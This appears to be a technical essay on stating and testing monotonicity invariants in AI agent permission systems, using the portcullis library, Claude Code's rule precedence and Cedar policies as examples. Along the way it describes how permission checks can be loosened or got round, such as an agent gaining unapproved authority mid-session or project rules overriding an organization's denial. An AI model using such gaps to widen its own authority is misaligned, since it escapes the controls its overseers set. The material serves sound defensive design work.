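# Stating and testing monotonicity invariants in AI permission lattices

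## Permission tiers as an ordered set

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read and edit files, run shell commands, fetch web pages or send messages. The model chooses which action to request, and a permission system allows the action, holds it for a person to approve, or blocks it. Many permission systems also let the user set a general level of trust before the work starts. Users assume that switching to a more cautious level will never allow an action that a less cautious level refuses.

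A monotonicity invariant is an exact requirement that, as an agent's settings move in one direction, its authority moves in one direction only. Before anyone can write or machine-check such a requirement, they need to define what makes one setting "more cautious" than another, and the mathematics of ordered sets provides a way to do this.

### What a permission system decides

The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes four terms that are often used interchangeably. Authority is the full range of resources that a user, agent or service may access and effects it may produce. A permission covers one specific operation. A grant gives the agent part of the user's authority under stated conditions, and an approval is a person's explicit confirmation that allows one sensitive operation or widens the grant. The list of tools an agent can call does not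 determine any of these, because an agent may be able to call a tool without having the right to use it.

Their example is an assistant that prepares a report from a set of records and sends it to a named recipient. Reading the records requires one permission. Processing them on an outside service requires another, because it discloses the records to that service. Sharing the draft with a second agent for review requires its own permission, and so does sending the finished report outside the organization. Having one of these permissions does not grant the next.

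The user states a goal and the agent works out how to reach it. As Zhou and Zhang point out, the plan is often incomplete when the user hands over authority, so nobody can list in advance exactly which permissions the task will need. Asking a person about every step would restore control but remove most of the automation. Designers therefore bundle permissions into tiers beforehand. A tier is one level of a permission scheme, whether the product calls it a mode, a trust level or a profile. The permission modes of commercial coding agents are tiers, for example.

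Nucleus, an open-source project for running agents that their users do not trust, ships more than a dozen named profiles, including `read-only`, `edit-only`, `local-dev` and `release`. Users choose a profile by name, and one design principle in the documentation is that "a developer should never need to think about lattices". That is a reasonable goal for a user interface, but the names suggest an order, with `read-only` permitting less than `release`. Someone has to check that this order holds for every operation.

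### Orders, meets and joins

A partial order on a set is a relation, written x ≤ y, with three properties. Every element satisfies x ≤ x. If x ≤ y and y ≤ z, then x ≤ z. If x ≤ y and y ≤ x, then x = y. For example, the three possible decisions about an action can be ordered as deny ≤ ask ≤ allow. Any two of them are comparable, so this is a total order, also called a chain.

A partial order can leave some pairs of elements incomparable. Suppose x and y are sets of rights, and x ≤ y means that y contains every right in x. Then {read} ≤ {read, write}, but {read} and {write} are incomparable because each contains a right that the other lacks. If one agent can only read and another can only write, it makes no sense to ask which has more authority, and the order doesn't rank them.

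Incomparable settings can still have a meet and a join. The meet of two settings is the most permissive setting that is at most as permissive as both, and the join is the least permissive setting that is at least as permissive as both. In the chain of decisions, the meet of ask and allow is ask, and their join is allow. For {read} and {write}, the meet is the empty set and the join is {read, write}. A lattice is a partially ordered set in which every two elements have a meet and a join. In a permission lattice, the elements are permission settings, ordered from less to more authority.

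Not every partial order is a lattice. Suppose a product offers just four tiers: {read}, {write}, {read, write, commit} and {read, write, push}. The last two both lie above {read} and {write}, but neither lies below the other, so {read} and {write} have no least upper bound, or join. Sandhu gives an example of the same shape in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (1993) and notes that any partial order can be made part of a lattice by adding the missing elements. The full set of permission settings can therefore be a lattice even when the named tiers alone do not form one.

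Lattices can be combined into a larger one, called a product lattice. Each of its elements is a tuple, and one tuple is at or below another when each of its entries is at or below the corresponding entry in the other. With one switch for file access and one for web access, (on, off) and (off, on) are incomparable. Their meet is (off, off) and their join is (on, on). Military security labels have this form, pairing a level such as secret or top secret with a set of project categories. In Sandhu's illustration, top secret with category A is above secret with category A and incomparable with secret with category B, and the join of top secret/A and secret/B is top secret with both categories. The number of elements grows quickly, since four levels and eight categories give 4 × 2⁸ = 1,024 labels, of which one scheme based on military practice used 21.

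A function f is monotone if it preserves order, meaning that f(x) ≤ f(y) whenever x ≤ y. With two tiers, cautious ≤ trusting, and three possible decisions about writing a file, deny ≤ ask ≤ allow, there are nine possible functions from tiers to decisions. Six are monotone, such as the one that denies the write in the cautious tier and asks in the trusting tier. The other three are more permissive in the cautious tier, which asks or allows when the trusting tier denies, or allows when the trusting tier asks. A real permission system also needs the requested action as an input, so its decision function takes a tier and an action and returns deny, ask or allow.

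### Ordering data and ordering rights

Computer security researchers first used lattices to classify data. In the mid-1970s, most access control mechanisms checked whether a program could open a file but did not track where the contents went afterwards. In *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, Denning (1976) gave every file, variable and user a security class, and defined a relation between classes in which A → B means that information in class A may flow into class B.

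Denning derived the lattice from what it means for information to flow. If a program may copy a into b and then b into c, a rule against copying a directly into c accomplishes nothing, so the relation must be transitive. A value computed from a and b needs a class that both inputs may flow into. Any place that may receive a and b separately can end up with their combination, so the class of the combined value must be the lowest one above both, which is the join. If there are finitely many classes and a lowest one for public constants, every pair also has a meet. In one of her examples, about records on individuals, medical information may flow only into objects whose class includes "medical", and a mixture of medical and financial information may flow only into objects whose class includes both.

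By 1993, when Sandhu surveyed this work, developers had built such models into a number of systems, mostly for the US defense sector and its allies. He allowed for exceptions to transitivity. For example, an organization may want secret information to reach the public only through a process that sanitizes it, so it permits the indirect flow but not the direct one. He also thought a plain partial order might sometimes suit better than a complete lattice.

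Moving up a permission lattice never takes a right away, but moving up an order on data labels can, even though the two orders look alike on paper. Some of the early systems that Denning describes gave each process a clearance. The process could read only from classes that may flow into its own, and write only into classes that its own may flow into. Raising the clearance therefore let the process read more but write to fewer places.

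The cautious way to combine two elements is also different, since it is the join for data labels and the meet for rights. When an agent mixes data from two sources, the join of their labels is at least as restrictive as either label, whereas the join of two permission settings is at least as permissive as either setting. Nucleus uses both kinds of order, and its *Verified Claims*, a list of machine-checked properties, covers them side by side. An order on rights can record that an agent may read a file and may push to a repository, but not whether the file's contents end up in the push, which is the gap Denning set out to close.

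### A running example: portcullis

Nucleus keeps its permission model in a library called portcullis, written in the programming language Rust. In version 1.0.0, portcullis' *capability.rs* defines 12 operations:

- reading, writing and editing files
- running shell commands
- searching for files by name and by content
- searching the web and fetching pages
- committing code, pushing it to a repository and opening a pull request
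- managing sub-pods, the isolated environments that Nucleus starts for further tasks

Each operation has one of three levels, ordered Never < LowRisk < Always. At Never the operation is off. At LowRisk the system approves low-risk uses automatically, and at Always it approves every use. A capability setting assigns a level to each of the twelve operations, so there are 3¹² = 531,441 settings, which form a product of twelve three-element chains.

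The portcullis code follows the definitions closely. It tests whether one setting is at or below another by comparing their levels for each operation, and the test fails if the first setting has a higher level for any operation. The meet takes the lower level for each operation and the join takes the higher. Under this test, neither of two profiles in the guide to Nucleus is at or below the other, because `edit-only` lets an agent change files without shell or web access, while `pr-review` lets it read code and use the web without changing anything.

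| Operation | `edit-only` | `pr-review` | Meet | Join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| read files | Always | Always | Always | Always |
| write files | LowRisk | Never | Never | LowRisk |
| edit files | LowRisk | Never | Never | LowRisk |
| search the web | Never | LowRisk | Never | LowRisk |
| fetch pages | Never | LowRisk | Never | LowRisk |
| shell, commit, push, pull request | Never | Never | Never | Never |

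The two profiles are incomparable. Their meet has the same levels as a third profile, `filesystem-readonly`, on all nine operations in the table. Their join matches no profile whose levels the guide spells out. The lowest of those profiles above both are `fix-issue`, `release` and `demo`, which also turn on the shell, commits, pushes and pull requests. A tool that rounded the join up to the nearest named profile would therefore give the agent four extra operations. Those three profiles have identical levels, so they are the same element of the capability lattice, though `demo` has a separate rule that blocks shell interpreters. The profiles `network-only`, `web-research` and `pr-review` do form a chain, in which web access stays the same and file reading rises from Never to LowRisk to Always.

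LowRisk is a level of automatic approval, not a requirement to ask a person. The file contains no rule for telling which uses of an operation are low-risk, so some other part of the system has to turn the level into a decision. An approval obligation requires a person to approve an otherwise permitted action before it happens. portcullis keeps these obligations separate from the levels, as a set of operations that need approval. One set of obligations is at or below another when it contains all of the other's members. For example, {push} is below the empty set because an agent that must ask before pushing has less authority than one that need not ask. The meet of two sets of obligations is their union, and the join is their intersection.

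There are 2¹² = 4,096 possible sets of obligations, which brings the number of combined settings to about 2.2 billion. Suppose one setting has pushing at Never with no obligations, and another has pushing at LowRisk with an obligation to ask first. Under the product order, the two are incomparable, because the first is lower on levels but its empty obligation set makes it higher on obligations. Most people would still call the first setting stricter, since it refuses every push. Comparing settings can therefore give a different answer from comparing the decisions they lead to, so anyone stating an invariant has to specify which comparison it uses.

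Defaults also depend on the direction of the order. If a configuration file omits the level for managing sub-pods, portcullis fills in Never, the bottom of the chain. If the file omits the approvals, the library fills in the empty set, the top of the obligation order. Other rules, such as the one against dangerous combinations of capabilities, may then add approvals. Developers can register operations beyond the twelve core ones, and any left unset also default to Never. The built-in "permissive" setting puts the twelve core operations at Always and registers no others, so it is no longer the top of the lattice once a developer adds a thirteenth. A complete setting in portcullis also has components for file paths, shell commands, spending and expiry times, each with its own order.

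Nucleus is a small project with extensive checks and little production use, so its portcullis library is a good example of how to write a permission order but weak evidence of how one works in production. The March 2026 README listed 942 tests for the library and described the lattice as heavily verified, but described the surrounding runtime as "not yet battle-hardened in production traffic". The proxy that checks an agent's tool calls worked in automated jobs on GitHub, while the version that isolates agents in virtual machines had no production deployment.

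Both the checks and the model have since changed. According to a comment in *capability.rs*, proofs were done with the tool Verus, which the developers later dropped. As of June 2026, the Nucleus documentation lists 113 checks with Kani, a tool that examines Rust code for every input within a fixed bound, and about 277 theorems in the proof assistant Lean. The project's list of verified claims refers to 13 capability dimensions, so the figure of 12 operations and the resulting 531,441 settings apply to version 1.0.0.

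## The invariants written as formulas

A function is monotone relative to two orders, one on its inputs and one on its outputs. The term "monotone permission system" is therefore ambiguous unless the developer specifies the function and both orders. Developers may compare two tiers, a parent agent and its child, a rule set before and after an edit, two descriptions of one request, two moments in a session, or the tests that two levels of autonomy require. A system can be monotone under one of these comparisons but not another, so each needs its own formula.

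In the formulas, ∀ means "for every", P ⟹ Q means that Q holds whenever P does, and d(t, a) is the decision about action a in tier t.

### Deny, ask and allow

The order deny < ask < allow ranks decisions by what can happen after them. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau et al., 2026) describes a proxy between an agent and the services it calls, with the same three outcomes, called deny, defer and permit. In its ordering, one policy result is at or below another when the second admits every exchange with the service that the first admits. A denial admits no exchange, a deferral admits only what a person approves, and a permit needs no approval.

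Ask sits strictly between deny and allow only if an unanswered request is refused. If unanswered requests go ahead, ask has the same result as allow, after a delay, whenever the approver is away. The proxy denies a deferred call when it expires. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) proposes a contract for high-risk agents in which a required review that misses its deadline leads to a deferral or a stop. The contract also makes an approval lapse if the input, the rules or the component changes before the agent acts. Otherwise, ask could admit an action that no person had approved in its final form.

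### Tier inclusion

For all tiers s and t and every action a:

∀ s, t, a: s ≤ t ⟹ d(s, a) ≤ d(t, a)

In words, no action gets a more permissive decision in a lower tier than in a higher one. For example, a cautious tier violates this if it asks before a push that a more trusting tier denies. Every counterexample consists of two tiers and an action.

Three decisions are sometimes too coarse. Two tiers may both allow a database query but return different fields, and d gives both the same value. Millstone and colleagues therefore compare whole plans. A plan contains the decision, the request as the proxy will send it, and the filters it will apply to the response. In their system, the data owner writes a policy that sets the maximum, and the agent builder may add a narrower one. They prove that the plan under both policies is at or below the plan under the owner's policy alone. This holds because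 only the owner's policy can make a call eligible, and every rule in the agent's policy is applied through a meet, which can't raise the result.

The theorem ranks plans, so a test that compares the returned rows can report a violation where there is none. Suppose the proxy returns at most ten records. A query for all issues returns the first ten, while a stricter query for open issues may return one that was thirtieth on the full list. The agent under the stricter plan then sees a record that the other agent did not, but it has no extra permission, because the looser plan also permits a request for that record.

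Tier inclusion also doesn't limit how permissive a function is overall. A function that allows every action in every tier satisfies it. A monotone rule may guarantee little, as Zabolotnii's experiment with a coding agent shows. The rule in the experiment added up weighted risk signals and refused an action once the sum reached a threshold, so a higher risk signal could never turn a refusal into a permission. With the paper's example weights and threshold, it admitted 56 of 63 constructed cases that should have been blocked. With a threshold tuned in hindsight, it was still monotone but matched a rule that refuses whenever any single check fails.

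### Why lists of obligations mislead

Developers often compare configuration files because they are easier to obtain than decisions. This gives wrong results for approval obligations, which portcullis orders so that adding one means less authority. A tier that may never push is stricter than one that must ask first, but it has no reason to list "ask before push", so the comparison doesn't rank it below the tier that asks.

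A model with one on/off switch for pushing and one possible obligation is small enough to check completely:

| Push switch | "Ask before push" listed | Decision about a push |
|---|---|---|
| off | no | deny |
| off | yes | deny |
| on | yes | ask |
| on | no | allow |

These settings form 16 ordered pairs, counting each setting paired with itself. In 11 of them, the first setting's decision is at or below the second's. Comparing the switch and the obligation separately accepts nine of these 11 and no others. In the two pairs it wrongly rejects, the first setting has the switch off and no obligation, and the second lists an obligation. This comparison therefore produces false alarms but never misses a violation.

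A developer can tolerate false alarms, but the same order also gives a bad join. For example, one setting never pushes and another asks first. Their join turns the switch on because one of them has it on, and it drops the obligation to ask because only one of them lists it. Unless another rule restores that obligation, the result allows a push that one setting denies and the other asks about. In the order on decisions, by contrast, the join of deny and ask is ask.

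The simplest repair is to compute each setting's decision for every action and compare the decisions. Another is to count an approval requirement only when the operation is on. Setting s is then at or below setting t if, for every operation, s has no higher level than t, and whenever s has the operation on and t requires approval for it, s requires approval too. In the small model, this ordering accepts exactly the 11 correct pairs. The two settings with the switch off become equivalent, so a permission lattice has to treat them as one element.

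### Attenuation

For every parent agent p and every child c to which it delegates:

∀ p, c: delegates(p, c) ⟹ C(c) ⊆ C(p)

Let C(x) be the set of things that agent x may do. The invariant C(child) ⊆ C(parent) means that a child never receives authority that its parent lacks. A parent that can read one folder violates this if it starts a child that can read the whole disk. *AgentKernel* (2026) applies the same inclusion to the maximum capabilities of child and parent, and enforces it with signatures so that a badly written policy cannot widen the set. In portcullis, the invariant is a property of a function: delegate(parent, request) ≤ parent for every possible request, including one for more than the parent has.

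Most of the work in applying ⊆ is defining the comparison it stands for. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) splits attenuation into four comparisons. The child's permissions and scope must lie within the parent's, its budget must not exceed what the parent has left, and its grant must not outlast the parent's. "Read customer case 123" is narrower than "read all support records", but a program can't determine that by comparing the two strings. Each implementation therefore has to define how it compares scopes, and a flawed definition weakens the invariant.

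Comparing one child at a time with its parent is also too weak for resources that agents use up. If a parent with $10 left starts two children with $10 each, both pass the comparison, but together they can spend $20. The AOS architecture therefore also requires the budgets of all concurrent children to sum to no more than the parent's remaining budget. This condition quantifies over sets of children, so a test that generates one parent and one child cannot catch this kind of combined overspending.

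### Adding a deny rule

Write d_R for the decision function that a rule set R produces. For every rule set R, every deny rule r and every action a:

∀ R, r, a: d_{R ∪ {r}}(a) ≤ d_R(a)

In words, adding a prohibition never makes any decision more permissive. The obvious way to break this is to let a project file's deny list replace the user's list. If a developer then adds "deny push" to the project, the user's "deny shell" stops applying.

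Millstone and colleagues prove a broader version for their proxy, in which a new restriction cannot enlarge the set of actions, records or fields that a plan admits. They exclude new permit rules, which exist to widen access. They also require every restriction to actually limit the agent. A proxy might drop a field from an update to limit what the agent can change, but if the service fills in missing fields with defaults, dropping "visibility: private" could publish the document. The proxy may therefore drop a field only where the service leaves the stored value unchanged, and must otherwise deny the call. Numeric limits need a declared direction for the same reason, because lowering a spending cap restricts an agent, while lowering the number of required reviewers loosens the restriction.

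### Withholding information

A request can carry facts about the user, the resource and the circumstances. If q and q′ are sets of such facts about the same request:

∀ q, q′: q ⊆ q′ ⟹ d(q) ≤ d(q′)

In words, leaving out information never gets the requester a better decision. Suppose a rule denies access to contractors and allows everyone else. A contractor who omits their employment status gets in, which violates the formula. Griesmayer and Morisset (2013) call this an attribute hiding attack in *Automated Certification of Authorisation Policy Resistance*. To satisfy the formula, a policy that denies access when some fact holds must also deny access when it is unknown whether that fact holds.

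The formula follows a definition in *Towards A Generic Formal Framework for Access Control Systems* (Crampton and Morisset, 2012), which leaves both orders open, so the same policy can be monotone under one order on decisions and not under another. For example, a policy that denies entry until the user adds a badge number, and then allows it, is monotone if deny is below allow. One order the paper considers places a third value, "not applicable", below both allow and deny, and leaves allow and deny incomparable. Under that order the policy isn't monotone, because extra information may change "not applicable" to allow or deny but may not change deny to allow.

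### Authority during a session

Let A_i be the agent's authority at step i of a session. For every session and every step i:

∀ i: no human grant between i and i + 1 ⟹ A_{i+1} ≤ A_i

In words, an agent's authority may increase only when a person grants the increase. An agent violates this if it loads a new skill halfway through its task and gains network access that nobody approved. The Nucleus documentation makes a stronger claim, with no exception for grants, that policy "can only stay the same or tighten during execution". The spending budget may only fall, and the session's recorded exposure to private data and untrusted content may only rise. An increase in exposure is also a tightening because it leaves the agent less freedom to act.

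Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, think a pure ratchet is too rigid for agents that work for a long time. A narrow grant eventually blocks useful work or produces so many confirmation prompts that people stop reading them. A broad one hands the agent more than it needs from the start. They fix a ceiling B when the user grants authority and let the active authority P_t move underneath it:

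∀ t: P_t = proposed authority at t ∩ B

Only a new grant from the user can replace B. Suppose the ceiling is {read, write} and the active authority goes from {read} to {read, write} and back. The first step violates the session formula if A means active authority, but neither step does if A means the ceiling. Either reading can be reasonable, but whoever writes the specification has to choose one. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) distinguishes three quantities for each agent: a baseline that the agent holds at rest, an envelope set by its owner, and a ceiling set by the organization. A claim that "authority never rises" could refer to any of them.

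### More autonomy, more verification

The remaining invariant is about the evidence that an agent must produce before anyone deploys it. Let V(i) be the amount of verification required at autonomy level i:

∀ i, j: i ≤ j ⟹ V(i) ≤ V(j)

In words, a more autonomous agent faces at least as much verification as a less autonomous one. A company violates this if it runs 200 test scenarios on agents that only make suggestions and 50 on agents that act alone.

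*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) uses a strict version for four levels. At L0 the agent makes recommendations and a person approves every action. At L1 a person approves its plans, at L2 it acts within set bounds and escalates when it is unsure, and at L3 it acts on its own and reports afterwards. Each level must have more test scenarios and a higher pass threshold than the level below it. Tuan and Sanyal call this an axiom rather than a theorem because engineers choose both numbers and nothing else in the framework forces the numbers to rise.

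Their own implementation has one pair of thresholds, approving an agent that passes at least 95% of its scenarios and rejecting one that passes fewer than 80%. If those figures apply at every level, they satisfy the version with ≤ and violate the strict one. The pilot study couldn't test the requirement either, because each of its 60 test suites contained 30 scenarios.

Even the strict version doesn't guarantee that an agent fit for a high level is also fit for the levels below. Suppose L1 requires 80% on ten scenarios, and L2 requires 90% on the same ten plus ninety others. An agent that fails five of the original ten and passes everything else scores 50% at L1 and 95% at L2, so it qualifies for L2, which grants more autonomy, but not for L1. Ruling this out takes a different formula, i ≤ j ⟹ Cert(j) ⊆ Cert(i), where Cert(i) is the set of agents that qualify at level i. Under this condition,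 raising the autonomy level never adds agents to the qualified set.

### Properties of two runs

A log from one session can't show whether tier inclusion holds. If the AI asked before a push under the cautious tier, whether that was acceptable depends on what the decision would have been for the same push under the trusting tier, which the log doesn't record.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) supplies the theory for requirements of this kind. A trace is the sequence of states in one run of a system. A trace property is a set of acceptable traces, and a system satisfies it if all the system's traces are in the set. "The system may not write to the network after reading from a file" is a trace property, because each run can be judged separately. So is ordinary access control, where each operation must match the rights of whoever requested it. A hyperproperty is a set of sets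 of traces, so the system's runs have to be judged together. The paper's standard example is noninterference, which requires that commands from users with high clearance have no effect on what users with low clearance observe. Finding a violation requires comparing a run with another that lacks those commands.

Tier inclusion is what Clarkson and Schneider call a 2-safety hyperproperty, meaning that a finite piece of two runs is enough to prove a violation and nothing later can undo it. *Hyperproperties* also shows that a system satisfies a k-safety hyperproperty exactly when k copies of the system, running side by side, satisfy a corresponding ordinary safety property. This makes such requirements practical to check. For tier inclusion, a checker evaluates the decision function on the same action once in each tier and asserts that the lower tier's decision is at or below the higher tier's.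 If the tiers are separate deployments, the checker can treat them as one combined system.

The logic HyperLTL can express this directly. As *Canonical Representations of k-Safety Hyperproperties* (2020) explains, its formulas quantify over traces and label each proposition with the trace it belongs to. In that style, for runs that consist of a single decision:

∀π ∀π′: (tier_π ≤ tier_π′ and action_π = action_π′) ⟹ decision_π ≤ decision_π′

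Every tier is at or below itself, so π and π′ can be two runs in the same tier with the same action. The formula then requires each decision to be at or below the other, so the decisions must be equal. A permission system that asks a language model to judge how risky a command is, and gets different answers on different days, therefore violates tier inclusion even if it has only one tier. Developers can avoid this by making the model's rating an input of the decision function and checking the invariant for each possible rating. This check does not test whether the ratings are accurate. Anything else that affects decisions, such as the time or the session's history, must also be the same in both evaluations. For this reason, Millstone and colleagues hold the rules, the credential and the external state fixed in their proofs.

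The invariants about deny rules and withheld information also compare two evaluations. Attenuation doesn't if the log records the authority of both parent and child, and neither does the session invariant if the log records the authority at each step and any human grants. A monitor can enforce those two while the agent works, but it could enforce tier inclusion only by also computing what other tiers would have decided. Assurance monotonicity needs no runs, since a reviewer can check it against the table of requirements for each level.

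Clarkson and Schneider also prove that removing runs from a system never breaks a safety hyperproperty. If tier inclusion holds for a product with forty tools, it still holds after the developer removes ten of them, as long as the decisions about the remaining tools stay the same. A new tool adds runs, so the developer has to check tier inclusion again.

### Declaring the order before checking it

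One reasonable objection to tier inclusion is that it assumes a ladder, and many useful tiers don't form one. In portcullis, for example, `edit-only` is incomparable with both `network-only` and `pr-review`. Zhang and Zhang argue that even the authority needed for one task may have no single minimum, because one workable plan may require a local secret and another a remote service. Zabolotnii cites a study in which frontier models choosing permissions for a task left out some that it needed and granted others that it didn't. A single setting that makes choices more cautious or more permissive overall cannot correct both errors.

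This is a good argument against ranking every tier, but it doesn't refute the invariant, because the formula starts with s ≤ t and so requires nothing of incomparable tiers. The objection does show that someone has to decide which tiers are comparable before looking at the decisions. If a program works out the order from the decisions, placing s below t whenever s is at least as strict on every action, tier inclusion is true by definition and no bug can violate it. *Governed Individuation* (2026) makes a similar point about the claim that every action a gate admits lies in the gate's own allow-set. Declaring too few tiers comparable has the same effect. Crampton and Morisset note that if the order on requests is just equality, every policy is trivially monotone, and the same is true for tiers. Declaring too many tiers comparable, for example by copying the order of the product's menu, produces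 violations that nobody intends to fix.

The declaration can be short because the order on decisions is transitive, so a developer only has to check neighboring tiers. In the chain `network-only`, `web-research`, `pr-review`, this means two comparisons for each operation. If both hold, the comparison between `network-only` and `pr-review` holds too.

Tiers for unattended work are a harder case. Suppose a supervised tier returns ask when an agent tries to rewrite a repository's history, and an overnight tier, which is otherwise more permissive, returns deny because nobody is there to answer. Most people would call that sensible, yet the lower tier has the more permissive decision. Declaring the two tiers incomparable would remove the violation, but also the check on every other action. A better solution is to make the presence of a reviewer an input of the decision function and compare the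 tiers with the same value for it. Both tiers then return ask when a reviewer is present and deny when none is.

The list of actions needs a similar decision. Suppose one tier allows the shell but denies the push tool, and another allows the push tool but denies the shell. By name, the two are incomparable. But an agent with a shell may be able to run the push command there, which would give its tier more authority. *Governed Individuation* therefore defines its lattice over effects, where x ⊑ y means "x exercises no more authority than y". This order is closer to what users care about, but someone must work out what effects each action can have. Zhang and Zhang's proof explicitly assumes that an action's real effects lie within those the monitor verified when it admitted the action. If a tool does more than its description covers, the formula can hold for every listed action while the agent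 exceeds its tier.

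## Merging rules from several levels

The formulas so far take the decision function d as given. In a deployed coding agent, several people write the rules that determine d. An organization sets policy for its staff, a project keeps settings in its repository, a user has personal settings, and someone may add rules for a single session. When these rules conflict over an action, the permission system must combine them into one decision. The way it combines them can break an invariant that each set of rules satisfies by itself.

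### How Claude Code reaches a decision

Claude Code is a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. Its settings come from five levels, which Anthropic's documentation ranks from highest precedence to lowest:

1. managed settings, which an organization deploys
2. command-line settings for one session
3. the user's private settings for one project
4. the settings that a project shares through its repository
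5. the user's settings for all projects

For most settings, Claude Code uses the value from the highest level that defines one. It combines lists instead, so each file can add permission rules without removing another file's.

A permission rule denies, asks about or allows the use of a tool, and can include a pattern. For example, `Bash(git push *)` matches shell commands that start with `git push`. Claude Code looks for a matching deny rule, then a matching ask rule, then a matching allow rule, and stops at the first match. As Anthropic explains, a more specific pattern doesn't change this order. A rule that denies every `aws` command also blocks `aws s3 ls`, even if another rule allows exactly that command.

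Hooks and permission modes also affect the result. Anthropic's guide for developers who build on Claude Code gives six steps for each tool call:

1. Hooks run. A hook is a script that checks calls before they execute. It can block a call, but if it approves one, Claude Code still checks the deny and ask rules.
2. If a deny rule matches, Claude Code refuses the call.
3. If an ask rule matches, a person decides, or an approval function that the developer supplies.
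4. The permission mode applies. `bypassPermissions` mode approves almost every call that gets this far, and `acceptEdits` mode approves file edits in the working directory. Manual mode, which asks before most edits, commands and network requests, passes the call on.
5. If an allow rule matches, Claude Code approves the call. Some calls, such as reading a file in the working directory, need no rule.
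6. A person or the approval function decides anything that is left. In `dontAsk` mode, Claude Code refuses it instead.

Leaving aside hooks and the calls that need no rule, the decision in Manual mode is:

d(a) = the lowest decision among the rules that match a, or ask if no rule matches

This is a meet over the matching rules. An allow rule changes the result only when no deny or ask rule matches, and then it raises the decision from ask to allow.

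Because deny and ask rules come before the mode, they still apply in `bypassPermissions` mode. Allow rules come after it, so they can't limit that mode. A developer who lists file reading as the only allowed tool and then turns on `bypassPermissions` gets an agent that can also edit files and run shell commands.

Claude Code treats grants more cautiously than restrictions. A project's allow rules take effect only after the user confirms they trust the folder, while its deny and ask rules apply immediately. It also matches allow rules more strictly. If a path is a symbolic link (a file that points to another file), an allow rule applies only if both the link and its target match, but a deny rule applies if either does. If a shell command has several parts, every part needs permission, and one denied part blocks the whole command.

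### Cedar's two kinds of policy

Cedar is an open-source language for authorization policies, developed by Amazon Web Services (AWS). Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, the company's service for running agents, uses it in a gateway between agents and the remote tools they call. As AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains, each policy either permits or forbids requests that meet its conditions. The decision rule is:

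d(a) = allow if some permit policy matches a and no forbid policy does; deny otherwise

AWS summarizes this as "default deny, forbid wins, no ordering". In one of its examples, a permit policy covers refunds under $500, and a forbid policy covers refunds more than 90 days after the order. The gateway allows a $300 refund after 30 days. It refuses the same refund after 120 days because the forbid policy matches, and it refuses a $700 refund at any time because no permit policy matches. The order in which the policies are listed doesn't affect these decisions.

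Cedar and Claude Code both give restrictions precedence, but Cedar denies requests that match no rule, while Claude Code's decision depends on the mode. This matters when an administrator forgets a restriction or writes a pattern that misses some cases. Claude Code's `bypassPermissions` mode allows almost any call left unrestricted, whereas Cedar allows such a call only if a permit policy covers it. Cedar also has no "ask" decision, so a system that needs human approval has to add it elsewhere.

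A drawback of giving restrictions precedence is that nobody can make an exception by adding a permission. In another of AWS's examples, one policy permits refunds under $100 for gold customers, and another forbids refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers, so the permit policy never has any effect. AWS uses automated reasoning to check policy sets for such conflicts, but the policy's author still has to fix the forbid policy.

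The invariant about adding a deny rule doesn't cover edits inside a rule. AWS describes a policy that permits bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 items unless they include limited-edition products. Someone then limits the exception to orders of more than 200 items. The new policy allows a discount on 73 limited-edition items, which the old one denied, even though the extra condition looks like a restriction.

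### One command under three schemes

Suppose an organization denies `git push` and one of its projects allows it. If the system merges the rules and gives deny rules precedence, it refuses the push. If the more specific level overrides the more general one, the project's rule allows the push. If the system reads the rules in file order and stops at the first match, the result depends on which file it reads first. The table adds two variations.

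| Rules about `git push` | Deny first | More specific level overrides | First match, organization's file first | First match, project's file first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| organization denies, project allows | deny | allow | deny | allow |
| organization denies, project asks | deny | ask | deny | ask |
| organization allows, project denies | deny | deny | allow | deny |

The three schemes produce different results in every row, but all of them can satisfy the invariant that adding a deny rule never makes a decision more permissive. Under first match, a new deny rule has no effect if it comes after another matching rule, and otherwise it makes the decision a denial. Under override, the invariant holds if the system compares levels separately for each action, but fails if a project's deny list replaces the organization's whole list. A test of this invariant alone could pass even under a scheme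 that lets any project cancel the organization's ban.

Two other requirements separate the schemes. One is that a denial is final:

∀ R, a: some deny rule in R matches a ⟹ d_R(a) = deny

The other extends the invariant about deny rules to ask rules, so that adding one never makes a decision more permissive.

| Requirement | Deny first | More specific level overrides | First match |
|---|---|---|---|
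| adding a deny rule never loosens a decision | yes | yes, if levels are compared per action | yes |
| adding an ask rule never loosens a decision | yes, if unmatched actions get at least ask | no | no |
| a denial is final | yes | no | no |

The ask rule is easier to overlook. A project's developers might add "ask before push" to restrict the agent. If project rules override the organization's, the new rule instead gives the agent more authority by turning the organization's denial into a prompt. Even if deny rules take precedence, an ask rule can have this effect when the system denies unmatched actions by default, because it raises the decision from deny to ask.

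Override is reasonable when an organization wants to ban pushes in general but let a few projects make exceptions, because the people on those projects know what their work needs. With deny first, the organization has to write the exceptions into its own rule, which is more work for a central administrator but means the organization approves every exception.

None of the three schemes guarantees tier inclusion. Suppose a project has a cautious profile with no rule about pushing, because its authors didn't expect the agent to push, and a trusting profile that asks before pushing. If the organization allows pushes, deny-first merging returns `allow` for the cautious profile, because a missing rule adds no restriction, and `ask` for the trusting one.

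Deny-first merging preserves tier inclusion if the lower tier has every deny and ask rule of the higher one, the higher tier has every allow rule of the lower one, and unmatched actions get at least ask. If a deny rule matches in the lower tier, that tier returns deny, the lowest possible decision. Otherwise no deny rule matches in the higher tier either, so the higher tier returns at least ask. The lower tier can then exceed it only by returning allow, which requires a matching allow rule and no matching ask rule. In that case the higher tier returns allow too.

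### Exceptions in Claude Code

Claude Code's documentation describes several cases that don't follow the deny-first formula, including one in the syntax for file rules. A pattern that starts with `!` in a deny list exempts files from the rules before it, so `Read(*.env)` followed by `Read(!sample.env)` blocks every `.env` file except the sample. Adding an entry to a deny list can therefore loosen a decision, and the order of entries matters. Anthropic applies such a pattern only to rules from the same source, so a project can't use one to cancel the organization's denial. A developer who tests the invariant should either classify these entries as permissions or expect counterexamples.

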